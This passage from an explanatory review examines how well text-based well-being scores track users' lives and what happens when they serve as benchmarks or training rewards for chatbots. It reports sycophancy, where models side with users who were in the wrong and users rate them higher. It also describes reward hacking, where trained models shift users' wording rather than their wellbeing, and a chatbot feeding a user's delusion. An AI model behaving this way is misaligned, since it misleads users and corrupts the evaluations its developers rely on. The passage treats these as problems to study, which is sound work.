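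In the comparison described earlier, this index had no clear relationship with well-being in the World Values Survey. It did better on physical health. Iacus and colleagues compared tweets about pain and health limitations with the European Social Survey in 32 countries and found a latent correlation of 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.91). When they treated each year's data separately instead of averaging by country, the correlation was 0.23.

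### What the rater is asked to judge

Researchers have prompted models for different kinds of well-being ratings. Ringwald and colleagues told the models to respond as if they were the person in the diary, so the models were predicting a self-report. Loweimi and colleagues asked the models to assess well-being as a psychologist would, then compared the results with self-reports. A clinician may reasonably think that someone is doing worse than they say, so the role in the prompt could explain some of the gap between the models' low scores and people's own answers, but the study didn't test another role.

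Language models can also rate how beneficial a text is, rather than how happy its writer is. In *Beyond Likes*, Wu and Zhao (2025) had GPT-4o score Reddit comments from 0 to 10 for how constructive and beneficial they were, using a rubric based on PERMA, the Satisfaction with Life Scale, healthy social media use and character strengths such as kindness. A comment that praised someone's point and proposed more money for government auditors got 7, and a sarcastic complaint about repetitive posts got 3. A high score doesn't show that the writer is happy, because a lonely person can also write a generous comment.

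Wu and Zhao wanted to use GPT-4o's scores to influence what people post. They asked 496 Americans which of several comments they would most like to post. Those who saw only popularity ratings picked comments with an average GPT-4o score of 4.9, compared with 5.7 for those who also saw the GPT-4o scores. This is evidence that the scores affected which comments people chose, but not that they improved anyone's well-being.

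Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) studied the value of a life as a whole in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*. They wrote stories about fictional people that covered their work, family, income and age at death, among other details, and had GPT-5.4 and about 3,000 Americans choose which of two lives they would prefer for themselves. Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a randomly chosen person 66% of the time when it answered immediately and 68% when it reasoned first. The model's agreement rate was higher partly because its choices were more consistent. When shown the same pair again, it repeated its choice more than 90% of the time, compared with 74% for people.

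The model therefore predicts well which lives Americans would typically choose, but a person living a less popular life may still be very satisfied with it. If a developer used such a rater on users' messages, it would tend to give high scores to long, prosperous lives and might give a low score to a monk who was happy with his choices.

### Prompts, versions and length

Loweimi and colleagues and Ringwald and colleagues each describe one scoring prompt, so their results don't show how much the scores would change with different wording. The clearest evidence on prompt wording comes from related tasks. In *Systematic Evaluation of GPT-3 for Zero-Shot Personality Estimation*, Ganesan, Lal and colleagues found that GPT-3, a model from 2020, came close to an existing trained system at broad personality classifications when the prompt included information about the trait.

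Abdel Haq and colleagues found that letting GPT-5.4 reason before it answered made it better at predicting people's choices but worse at weighing one part of life against another. Their results imply that when the model answered at once, it valued a longer life, relative to income, about 45% more than people did. When it reasoned first, the difference rose to about 127%. Its valuation of hardship at work went from about 31% below the human one to about 75% above it.

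The order of the stories mattered too. When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, its bias towards one position was about five times as strong as people's and in the opposite direction. With reasoning, its bias was 1.7 times as strong as people's and in the same direction. Researchers can cancel this bias by showing each pair in both orders. It is harder to correct a rater that reads one message at a time and tends, for example, to avoid the top of the scale.

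Changing the model can affect scores more than changing the prompt. In Loweimi and colleagues' study, scores from Gemma 3 27B and QwQ 32B correlated nearly equally with people's own answers, but their averages were 26 points apart. A company that replaced one model with the other halfway through a year would see its average score shift by about one and a half standard deviations, even if nobody's well-being had changed. Commercial models can also change without notice. Abdel Haq and colleagues used a dated version of GPT-5.4 for this reason, and Ringwald and colleagues list the stability of scores across updates as an open problem. One precaution is to keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever the model changes.

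Newer models can still make the same errors as older ones. In September 2026, researchers had six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, predict the life satisfaction of 93,901 people from survey profiles rather than the people's own words. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) reports that the predictions varied too little, as did those in the 64-country study by Pataranutaporn and colleagues.

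Findings differ on whether it is worth training a model for the task. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that the more closely a model was adapted to the task, the better its scores agreed with self-reports, and that zero-shot models did worst. But Wright and colleagues found that zero-shot scores agreed with self-reports about as well as established benchmarks or better, including machine learning models built for the purpose. The two studies used different kinds of text, so the value of training may depend on what people were asked to write or say.

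Longer texts should contain more evidence, provided the extra text is relevant. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* cites studies in which extended conversations such as interviews gave better estimates of personality. However, Ringwald and colleagues had about 15 diaries per person, or some 1,800 words, and reached roughly the same correlation as Loweimi and colleagues did with 150 words, though the two studies measured different things. At CLPsych, adding four earlier posts cut the zero-shot model's typical error from 2.2 points to 1.3 for people who were doing badly, but raised it from 1.8 to 2.7 for those who were doing well. The model may have given too much weight to troubles from which the writers had recovered.

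About 40% of the Scottish recordings contained fewer than 100 words, and the shortest had nine. The prompt still required six scores for each recording. Letting a model answer "cannot tell" would avoid some baseless scores, but the remaining scores would then describe only people who say a lot about themselves.

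## Using text-based scores to judge whether an AI system is good for its users

Most of the tests described so far check whether a program can tell satisfied people from dissatisfied ones. But to judge an AI system, a researcher has to detect a change in users' satisfaction that the system caused. A program that relies on signs of income and education could miss such a change, since using a chatbot for a month won't change a person's income or education.

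Evaluators also need a suitable comparison to tell whether the system caused a change in users' scores. If users write more cheerfully in June than in January, the reason may be the weather. If heavy users are lonelier than light users, the reason may be that lonely people chat more. The usual solution is a randomised trial, which assigns users to versions of the system by chance, so that any lasting difference between the groups comes from the system or from luck.

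### How large an effect a score can detect

Suppose a researcher runs such a trial and scores what people in each group write. A simple model of the difference between the groups is

change in score = r × change in well-being + direct effect on wording,

with everything in standard deviations. The correlation r appears because a score that tracks well-being loosely also responds to it weakly. If well-being rises by one standard deviation, the score rises by only r standard deviations on average. The direct effect is any change in what people write that doesn't come from a change in how their lives are going. Users might copy the assistant's upbeat phrasing, for example, or thank it more often.

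For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people a trial needs in each group is about 16 divided by the square of the effect in standard deviations. Suppose an assistant raises life satisfaction by 0.1 standard deviations, or about 0.14 points on the seven-point Satisfaction with Life Scale. In the table, questionnaire answers stand for well-being itself, and the correlations come from earlier studies.

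| Measure | r | Effect on the measure | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 1 | 0.1 | 1,600 |
| Written answers about satisfaction and harmony | 0.80 | 0.08 | 2,500 |
| Best LLM rater on a minute of speech | 0.44 | 0.044 | 8,300 |
| Model trained on Facebook posts | 0.33 | 0.033 | 14,700 |

A company with hundreds of millions of users can easily find 14,700 people per group, so it can work around the weak signal. The assistant's direct effect on wording is a much bigger problem. If the assistant also makes people's wording more cheerful by 0.05 standard deviations, that exceeds the 0.033 that comes from the change in their well-being. The score then rises by 0.083 in total, and dividing by 0.33 to recover the change in well-being would give 0.25, when the true change is 0.1.

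An assistant that had no effect on users' well-being would still raise the score by 0.05, and one that lowered well-being by 0.1 would raise it by 0.017. Adding more users would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

The value of r may also be too high, because it describes differences between people rather than changes within them. In Ringwald and colleagues' video diaries, r was 0.42 across people but only 0.28 from day to day. If r were 0.15 for the kind of change an assistant causes, the trial would need about 71,000 people per group.

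Measuring everyone before the trial as well as after it reduces these numbers, because the researcher can adjust for initial differences. The required sample is multiplied by 1 − (retest correlation)², so the reduction is larger for steadier measures. With the retest correlations given earlier, 0.84 for the questionnaire after a month and 0.62 for the Facebook language score over six months, the questionnaire would need about 470 people per group and the language score about 9,000.

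A researcher could try to estimate the direct effect and remove it, which requires questionnaire answers from both groups. If the questionnaire score rises by 0.1 and the text score by 0.083, the direct effect is 0.083 − 0.33 × 0.1, or 0.05. But a trial that measures the questionnaire's rise precisely enough for this already shows whether well-being improved, so the text score adds nothing. The correction would be useful only if it carried over to other users or later versions of the assistant, and a new version may affect wording differently.

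Another weakness of found text is that it stops when the user leaves. Users who solve their problem and no longer need the chatbot produce no more text to score, and neither do users who give up on it in disgust.

### Mood within Claude conversations

AI companies have plenty of found text from users' conversations. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) used automated tools to analyse about 4.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's AI assistant, from two weeks in April 2025. It identified 131,484, or 2.9%, in which people had come for emotional or psychological reasons, such as coaching, counselling, company or relationship advice.

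Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) measures mood change by comparing users' first three messages with their last three, in non-roleplay conversations with at least six user messages. A small language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rated the sentiment from very negative to very positive, and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale from −1 to +1. On average, conversations of every type ended slightly more positively than they began, though no change was the most common result and large swings in either direction were rare.

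The full prompt, in the appendix, instructs the model to ignore the subject and rate only how the person expresses themselves. It gives the example "I feel such peace thinking about death", which the model should rate as positive. This rule is reasonable for measuring tone, but a measure of well-being should treat the same message as a possible emergency.

Anthropic tested the ratings on film reviews and tweets that already had labels. The ratings matched the labels 92% of the time for one set of reviews, 84% for another and 68% for tweets, which had three possible labels instead of two. The company also had people review the disagreements by hand. None of this involved asking users how they felt, so r for this score is unknown.

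The researchers wrote that they had measured language in single conversations and couldn't claim lasting emotional benefits or make causal claims about people's lives. They also wrote that they had not studied whether users became emotionally dependent. They told a reporter that the results were preliminary, according to Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025).

A footnote in the study describes what may be the largest problem. People tend to start by presenting a difficulty, which sounds negative, and then discuss it in more neutral language. Someone who opens with "I had a horrible row with my sister" and closes with "OK, I'll ring her tomorrow, thanks" scores higher at the end, whether or not they feel any better. In the model above, this is a direct effect on wording, and it would probably appear in a conversation with almost any helpful listener. People also tend to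 seek advice at a low point, and many would have recovered somewhat anyway.

Comparing two versions of Claude on randomly assigned users would cancel out much of this, because conversations with both would have the same general shape. The study had only one arm, so it can't show how much of the rise, if any, came from Claude.

Anthropic found the absence of clear negative spirals reassuring. The narrow range of changes is evidence against many conversations becoming sharply more negative, but it is weaker evidence about conversations that harm users while they sound cheerful. For example, a user may sound happier with every message as a chatbot encourages a grandiose delusion. The researchers deliberately left delusions for a separate study.

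### Emotional classifiers and a month-long trial of ChatGPT

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the MIT Media Lab combined automated scoring with questionnaires in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). The scoring used 25 classifiers, each a prompt asking a language model whether a certain emotional sign is present. Five broad classifiers check a whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem or possible dependence. If a relevant broad classifier gives a positive result, the program applies narrower ones, which check, for example, whether the user is seeking support or whether the assistant calls the user by a pet name.

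The researchers ran these classifiers on more than 3 million conversations, which no person read. They compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of that mode on at least one day. Even among the roughly 6,000 power users, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a small group triggered them in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would barely change even if the effects on such a small group were large.

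Phang and colleagues compared the classifier results with survey answers from about 400 users who mostly chatted in English. They grouped these users by how strongly they agreed that ChatGPT was a friend. Those who agreed tended to trigger the broad classifiers more often, as well as narrower ones for affection and seeking support. The researchers present this as a trend across groups and don't give a correlation. The question was also about how people saw ChatGPT, so a match between the answers and the classifier results can't show that the classifiers measure how users' lives are going.

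As a second check, in the randomised trial, people who reported more loneliness at the start later triggered the classifiers more often, and people with more social contact triggered them less. Initial emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it showed no similar pattern, although there is a classifier for each. This suggests that the classifiers detect emotional conversation in general better than they distinguish the particular problems they are named after.

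Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in full in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 of the 2,539 recruits completed the study. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. The outcomes were loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. All four matter for well-being, but none is life satisfaction, and someone could become slightly more dependent on a chatbot while growing more satisfied with life.

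On average, people ended the month less lonely, but they also socialised less. Every group used ChatGPT, so these changes could be due to holidays or the season rather than the chatbot. Phang and colleagues say they would add a group that didn't use AI if they ran the trial again.

People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent than others who had started at the same level. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot but not the amount of use, so this doesn't show that longer use caused these differences. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might well have chatted more and become lonelier.

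On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, the two voice groups finished only 0.03 and 0.04 points below the text group after adjusting for time spent. With about 330 people in each group, chance would typically produce a gap of about 0.03 points, even after accounting for initial loneliness. The reported p-value of 0.005 for the neutral voice therefore looks too low.

In the trial, people who typed their messages shared problems, sought support and revealed personal matters more often than people who spoke. Fang and colleagues suggest that this is because typing is more private, especially in public places. If that is right, a classifier would rate the same person as more troubled when typing than when talking, even if their well-being was the same. A company that introduced a voice mode could therefore see signs of distress fall just because users were speaking where others could hear them.

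In OpenAI's preliminary data on ordinary use, the difference was reversed, and most of the classifiers triggered three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text ones. Phang and colleagues think that people looking for an emotional connection choose voice. Anyone who compared the two modes using ordinary logs would have concluded that voice makes conversations more emotional, but the randomised comparison does not support that.

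Some of the classifiers score the assistant's messages instead of the user's. Phang and colleagues warn that an engaging model may express affection whatever the user does. In the trial, the engaging voice triggered more of these classifiers than the neutral voice, but the users' messages showed no clear difference. Combining both kinds of message into one score would have made a change in the chatbot's manner look like a change in its users.

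### Advice that people followed

A larger trial, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), measured well-being more broadly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, recruited 2,302 people chosen to represent the British population and had them talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group of about a ninth of the participants discussed their hobbies. Everyone answered questionnaires before the chat, straight after it and two to three weeks later. The researchers combined ten of these questionnaires, on depression, anxiety, mood and other aspects of well-being, into one score.

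Three-quarters of those who discussed a problem later said they had followed the model's advice, as did 62% of those who rated their problem as very severe. Compared with the control group, their well-being was 0.09 lower immediately after the chat (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03) and 0.02 lower at the follow-up (−0.07 to 0.04). Scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation near 1, so the follow-up interval rules out a lasting advantage of 0.1, the size used in the example above. The team achieved this precision with only about 250 people in the control group because it had measured everyone at the start.

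The trial shows that one session of personal advice from an AI was no better for people than one pleasant chat with an AI about hobbies. Since both groups talked to an AI, it doesn't show that talking to one has no effect. It also doesn't rule out benefits from months of use, or for people in serious difficulty. The researchers filtered out harmful replies, so the advice was a little safer than what an ordinary user would get.

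At the end of the conversation, chatting about hobbies came out ahead of discussing a problem, probably because thinking about a problem is unpleasant. Two or three weeks later, there was no difference between the two. A score computed from the last few messages can only capture the first result. Anderson and colleagues argue more generally that single-session tests miss harms such as regret and growing reliance, which build up through many small nudges.

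Users' own impressions would also have been misleading. When Luettgau and colleagues asked whether the advice had made people feel better, those who had followed it rated it about a point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't. Their well-being had also improved by 0.11 more. But in the control group, people who followed suggestions about their hobbies gave similarly high ratings and had improved by 0.17 more than those who didn't, so these differences aren't good evidence that the advice worked. Perhaps people who are ready to make changes both follow advice and feel better, whatever the advice is about.

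The control group was equally important for judging harm. Between 6% and 8% of participants got noticeably worse on short tests for depression or anxiety, enough to pass the threshold that suggests a clinical problem. The proportion was about the same in the control group, who had discussed their hobbies, but the figure would have been alarming without that comparison.

This trial also provides a rare comparison between a score computed from chats with an assistant and what the users themselves reported. The team used a language model to rate how serious each person's problem was from the conversations. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.35 with people's own ratings, nearly the same as the 0.33 for life satisfaction and Facebook posts. One might have expected closer agreement in this trial, because the severity of one problem is narrower than life satisfaction and people had just been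 talking about it at length.

### Replies that people liked

Companies also judge their models by users' ratings of answers, or by whether users come back. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested whether people's approval of an answer reflects how it affects them. They studied sycophancy, which is unwarranted agreement with the user or praise for them. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On posts from a Reddit forum where strangers judge personal conflicts, the models sided with the writer in 51% of the cases where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

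The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each described a real conflict from their past and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. They answered the questions below on scales from 1 to 7.

| Question | Endorsing model compared with disapproving model |
|---|---|
| How far they felt in the right | +1.04 |
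| How willing they were to repair the relationship | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answers | +0.46 |
| How likely they were to use the model again | +0.61 |

Anyone choosing between the models by user ratings would therefore have picked the one that left people less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. Participants often called the endorsing model objective, fair or honest, so asking them whether it was biased might not have revealed the problem either.

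Willingness to make up with someone is not the same as well-being, and the experiments measured neither life satisfaction nor what happened to the relationships afterwards. Some participants in the live chats may have been in the right and owed no apology. The comparison also had no neutral model, because participants tended to read neutral answers as agreement, so the results can't show how much of each difference came from the endorsement and how much from the disapproval. They do show that approval and a plausible part of a good life can move in opposite directions, so approval is unsafe as the only measure.

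Cheng and colleagues did not compute a well-being score from the chats. People probably write more contentedly just after being told that they behaved well than just after being told that they didn't. If so, a score based on the last few messages would also have been higher for the endorsing model.

Text was useful in another way. The researchers had participants write to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had received a disapproving answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an endorsing one. This worked because the researchers were looking for a specific act in a letter written for the purpose. Apologising in a letter is the behaviour itself, or close to it, whereas a cheerful tone is only indirect evidence of well-being.

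### Benchmarks that grade the replies

The most common way to test a model's effect on well-being is with a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or situations. In a flourishing benchmark, graders score the model's replies by how well they should support a good life. This costs little to run, can be done before release, and avoids the problem of users' wording because no users take part. But the scores are useful only if the graders are right about what helps people.

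*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,229 questions on seven areas of life: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. More than three-quarters of the questions have a correct answer, and many of these come from existing exams in subjects such as anatomy and philosophy. The rest ask for advice. A language model in the role of an expert grades each reply using a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the advice can be acted on. A reply about retirement savings can also earn credit for relationships if it suggests talking to one's family.

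The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven area scores (the seventh root of their product), so one weak area pulls it down. The best of 28 models, OpenAI's o3, scored 72 out of 100. Its lowest area score was 43, for faith, which the team added to an existing Harvard framework. The framework's author, Tyler VanderWeele, regards religious community as a path to flourishing rather than a part of it. Without the faith score, o3 would have scored 78 overall.

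The graders did poorly at distinguishing good advice from bad, at least on health. On factual health questions, o3 got 78% right and Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model that can run on a phone, got 23%, but the graders gave their health advice 92 and 88 out of 100. Someone who relied on the smaller model for medical advice would presumably do much worse. The graders apparently mostly rewarded things that both models do well, such as sounding caring and practical.

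*Positive Alignment* (2026) criticises such benchmarks for consisting largely of single questions and answers, since effects on people develop over many exchanges. A newer benchmark, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), partly addresses this by using six-turn conversations between ten recent models and simulated users, which are language models playing teenagers or adults. A judge model then checked 48,540 of these conversations for 809 kinds of behaviour, some desirable and some harmful.

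The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the tests designed for it and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. They differed much more in avoiding harm than in showing desirable behaviour, with harm-avoidance scores ranging from 29.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 68.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The models did worst at supporting learning, where they avoided harmful behaviour, such as doing a student's work, in only 16.3% of tests.

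Human experts' majority verdicts agreed with the judge model's in 83.3% of the conversations they reviewed. This is good agreement, since guessing would have produced about 50%, but it concerns only what the assistant did. Each test is built on an assumption about whether that behaviour helps or harms people. For example, a model scores worse on ImpactBench if it leads with a recommendation when someone is choosing between two jobs, because the choice should remain the user's. Some people would welcome a recommendation, and only a study of people could show whether it leaves them better off.

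Fang and colleagues' trial shows that better-looking replies needn't come with better outcomes. Their classifiers rated 47% of ChatGPT's text messages as empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. The text version also reminded users more often of the value of human company. A flourishing benchmark would probably have ranked it first, but for the same amount of use, its users finished the month slightly lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot than users of either voice. These differences were tiny, and typing differs from talking in other ways, so the trial is far from proof that warm replies do harm.

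Archiwaranguprok and colleagues agree that researchers will eventually have to relate the behaviours to validated human outcomes. The obvious test is to randomly assign people to different models and see whether models with higher benchmark scores leave their users better off. This would be expensive, because each model would need its own group of hundreds or thousands of people, and even with ten models, the correlation between benchmark scores and outcomes would have to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant.

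Because long studies are hard to run, *Positive Alignment* proposes looking for short-term measures that predict long-term flourishing, such as an immediate rise in how capable, independent and connected to others a user feels. These measures would at least come from the user. But they are only useful for this purpose if they predict what happens later, and in the British advice trial, the difference in well-being right after the conversation had almost disappeared within three weeks.

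## Using text-based scores as a training reward

A developer who can score users' writing for well-being could also train a model to raise that score. The argument for doing so is short:

1. Users' well-being is closer to what we want from an AI system than clicks or approval.
2. What people write contains information about their well-being.
3. A score computed from their writing keeps tracking their well-being while training pushes the score up.
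4. So training a model to raise the score will improve users' lives.

The case against training on clicks and approval is fairly strong when people want help with their lives. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people preferred the model that left them less willing to repair a relationship. Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking what someone's ambiguous romantic signals mean. A rater who saw the comforting answer "They're probably just busy" once would probably approve. Repeated for weeks, that answer can delay an honest look at the situation, but ratings of single replies would not penalize it for this. Anderson and colleagues accept immediate approval as a reasonable target for summaries or code. But developers can only train on a measurement of well-being, and if it is a poor one, the result may be worse than training on an inferior target that is measured well.

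Text-based scores of well-being correlate with questionnaire results, from about 0.33 for Facebook posts to 0.80 for answers to a direct question. These correlations describe differences between people, but a reward has to show which of two replies did the same person more good, and the signal for that is probably weaker. A weak signal can still work, because training averages over thousands of conversations and errors unrelated to the model's replies tend to cancel out.

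The weakest assumption is that the score will keep tracking well-being, because training itself could make that false. The correlations come from people who had not been exposed to a model trained to make them sound happier. A reply can change the wording of someone's next message within seconds, while a change in their life usually takes much longer, so a model is likely to learn to change what people write before it learns to change their lives. A high correlation measured before training can't rule this out, so researchers would have to measure well-being again afterwards, using something other than the score.

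### How users' words become a reward

Suppose a user writes, "I failed my driving test again." The model replies, and the user writes back, "Thanks, I feel a bit less stupid now." A program scores the user's second message, and the training procedure makes the model more likely to give similar replies if the score is high and less likely if it is low. The procedure repeats this over many conversations.

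A score means little on its own, because some people sound gloomy whatever the model does, so the procedure has to compare it with something. In a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model attempts the same conversation several times, and each attempt gets

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If four attempts score 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.14. The best attempt has an advantage of about +1.4, so its replies become more likely. The worst has an advantage of about −1.4, so its replies become less likely. The other two have no effect. The calculation is the same whether the best attempt scored well because the model gave useful advice or because it told the user that the examiner was an idiot.

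A real person can't have the same conversation four times, and if the model talks to four different people instead, much of the variation in their scores will come from differences between the people. Researchers get around this in two ways. Some collect many conversations with real people and learn from the stored text. Others replace the person with a simulated user, which can start from the same point as often as needed. Simulated users are cheap and put no one at risk, but they have no well-being that the training could improve.

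### Quick scores and slow effects

Most of the benefit of good advice comes after the conversation, when the user acts on it by, say, calling their sister or changing jobs. A score computed after every message misses this benefit, but a model can learn from it much more easily. Suppose, using invented figures, that the better of two replies raises the mood of the user's next message by 0.2 standard deviations and their life satisfaction a month later by 0.01. By the rule used earlier, 16 divided by the square of the effect, a developer would need about 400 people per reply to detect the difference in mood and 160,000 to detect the difference in life satisfaction. The developer would also have to wait a month for the life satisfaction result.

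During that month, the user may have exchanged hundreds of messages with the model, fallen ill or been promoted. Working out which reply deserves credit for a later result is called the credit-assignment problem. Anderson and colleagues argue that developers respond by training on plentiful signals, such as engagement or emotional resonance, and end up with models that are good at raising those signals, but that nobody has modelled the real goal.

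The problem appears even in short conversations. In *EIBench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models in conversations of at most eight turns with simulated users. Each user's state consists of two numbers from 0 to 100, which represent how upset they are and how willing they are to trust and engage with the model. The final score is 0 if the user ends where they started, up to 100 if they reach a realistic good outcome, and down to −100 if the relationship breaks down.

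Before training, the small model Qwen3-8B scored −22.4, so it typically left simulated users worse off. Training with only the final score as the reward raised this to −4.9, and adding feedback after every reply raised it to +22.4. For this feedback, Zhu and colleagues calculated how much the user's state improved after each reply and then set

credit for a reply = advantage of the whole conversation + 15 × (improvement after this reply − average improvement per reply).

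If three replies change the user's state by 0.08, 0 and −0.02, the average is 0.02 and the adjustments are +0.9, −0.3 and −0.6. These add up to zero, so they move credit between replies without changing the total for the conversation. When the researchers did not subtract the average, the model reached only +10.0. If it is hard to tell which reply helped in a conversation of eight turns, it will be much harder over a month of someone's life.

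*MICA* (2026), a method for training models in long emotional support conversations, also rewards the change in a simulated user's state after each reply. Rewarding the state itself would give too much credit to a poor reply when the user was already doing well, and too little to a good reply when the user was doing badly. The changes add up to the user's total improvement. For example, if the state goes from 40 to 55 to 50 to 70, the changes of +15, −5 and +20 sum to 30. The model therefore gets feedback on each reply, while its total reward still depends on how much the user improves over the whole conversation.

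Techniques like this help distribute credit among replies, but Anderson and colleagues point out that someone still has to specify the long-term goal. Both systems base the total reward on a simulated user's state at the end of the conversation. Dividing that total more accurately among the replies doesn't make it a measure of effects a month later.

### Training on the sentiment of real users

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) did some of the earliest work on this kind of reward in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They set up a website where people could chat with more than 40 small chatbots, and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and bot replies. They measured users' sentiment with DeepMoji, a program trained on Twitter posts to predict which of 64 emojis would go with a text, and gave happier emojis higher weights.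 As a hypothetical example, if a smile had a weight of 1 and a crying face had a weight of −1, a message with a predicted 60% chance of the smile and 40% chance of the crying face would earn a reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

They trained new bots on the stored conversations instead of letting them learn live, so that they could test each bot before releasing it to the public. With stored conversations, researchers can also try a new reward without collecting more data, since they can score the same text again. But the conversations only contain people's reactions to replies that some bot gave. The training procedure has to estimate the reward for any other reply, and because it selects for the highest estimates, it favours replies whose reward it has overestimated.

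To limit this, the researchers added a penalty for drifting away from the original language model:

objective = reward / c − divergence from the original model.

The constant c sets the balance between the two parts. The divergence grows as the new model's word choices become less likely under the original. Each time the new model picks a word and gives it ten times the probability the original does, the penalty grows by ln 10, or about 2.3. One of the rewards was for asking questions. A bot trained without the penalty learned to ask one in every turn, at the maximum length, in sentences such as "where did you say to me?" Bots trained with the penalty used realistic language and became more polite and cheerful.

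The researchers then trained a separate bot on each reward and had paid workers chat with the bots. The workers rated each bot from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, for a total of 5 to 35. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, using a different original model and 45,179 pairs of messages.

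| What the bot was trained to increase | Total rating, 2019 comparison | Total rating, 2020 comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment in users' messages | 15.4 | 14.4 |
| Users' votes for its replies | 13.0 | 14.5 |
| Users' laughter | 13.0 | 14.3 |
| Its own questions | 14.7 | 14.1 |
| Variety in its own replies | not tested | 15.5 |
| Nothing (the original model) | 18.6 | 16.0 |

In the 2019 comparison, the bot trained on users' sentiment did best and the one trained on votes did considerably worse. Jaques and colleagues explain that people rarely voted, despite being instructed to, because it was a chore. Most replies therefore produced no vote to learn from. The main practical argument for text-based rewards is that they avoid this problem, since every message a user writes has some sentiment.

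The evidence that training on sentiment produces better bots is weak, however. The 2019 gap of 2.4 points is barely significant on its own, and comparing eight rewards made a chance gap more likely. In 2020, the bot trained on votes had a slightly higher total than the sentiment bot. The sentiment bot still led on the single rating for quality, 2.60 to 2.53, but each figure had a margin of error of about 0.5.

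None of the trained bots had a higher total rating than the original model. By the researchers' automatic measures, users reacted clearly more positively to one bot, trained on a combination of rewards, than to the original, but its total rating was 11.3, compared with 16.0 for the original. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the limited data led the bots to repeat a few replies that had earned high rewards, and they conclude that their rewards don't fully capture what makes a good conversation. These bots were tiny by modern standards, so a current model would probably not become so repetitive. Still, in this study a text-based reward rose without the benefit it was supposed to indicate.

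In 2020, the researchers also had about 30 possible rewards and chose those that were higher for replies with positive votes. They therefore validated the sentiment reward against approval, the signal that a well-being reward is meant to improve on.

### RLVER and its simulated users

The best-known recent system, *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), used simulated users to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to comfort and support people. The simulated users came from *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project, also at Tencent, that used them to test models.

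A language model, DeepSeek-V3, plays each user from a written profile. The profile covers their personality, job, hobbies and way of speaking, what has happened to them, and a hidden intention that they must not reveal. After each reply from the model in training, DeepSeek-V3 works through these steps:

1. It analyses what the reply is trying to express and whether this fits the user's hidden intention.
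2. It writes out the user's thoughts and feelings about the reply.
3. It raises or lowers an emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, by up to 10 points.
4. It writes the user's next message in a mood that matches the new score.

The conversation ends when the score reaches 100 or falls very low, or after a fixed number of turns. The reward is the final score divided by 100, so a conversation that ends at 65 earns 0.65. The language model that writes the user's messages also produces the score, so no separate program reads the messages.

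The 500 training scenarios cover subjects such as academic stress and quarrels with other people. In 66 of them, the user believes they did nothing wrong and wants the model to agree. Another 66 users want help reflecting on what happened, and 66 want a critical analysis of the problem. The rest want deep empathy (64), an attentive listener (63), an explanation of other people's behaviour (60), useful advice (58) or sincere praise (57). A model can't earn high rewards in every scenario with the same soothing reply, because some users want to be challenged. But when a user wants to hear that they are blameless, the reward favours saying so. The next section discusses the possible consequences.

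The researchers tried two training methods, GRPO and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO normally compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of the group average GRPO uses. They also tested whether having the model write a plan before each reply helped. The test used 100 new scenarios with the same eight intentions and the same kind of simulated user.

| Model | Average final score | Conversations that reached 100 | Conversations that ended below 10 |
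|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 2% | 76% |
| Trained with PPO, with planning | 79.2 | 42% | 9% |
| Trained with PPO, no planning | 61.7 | 24% | 23% |
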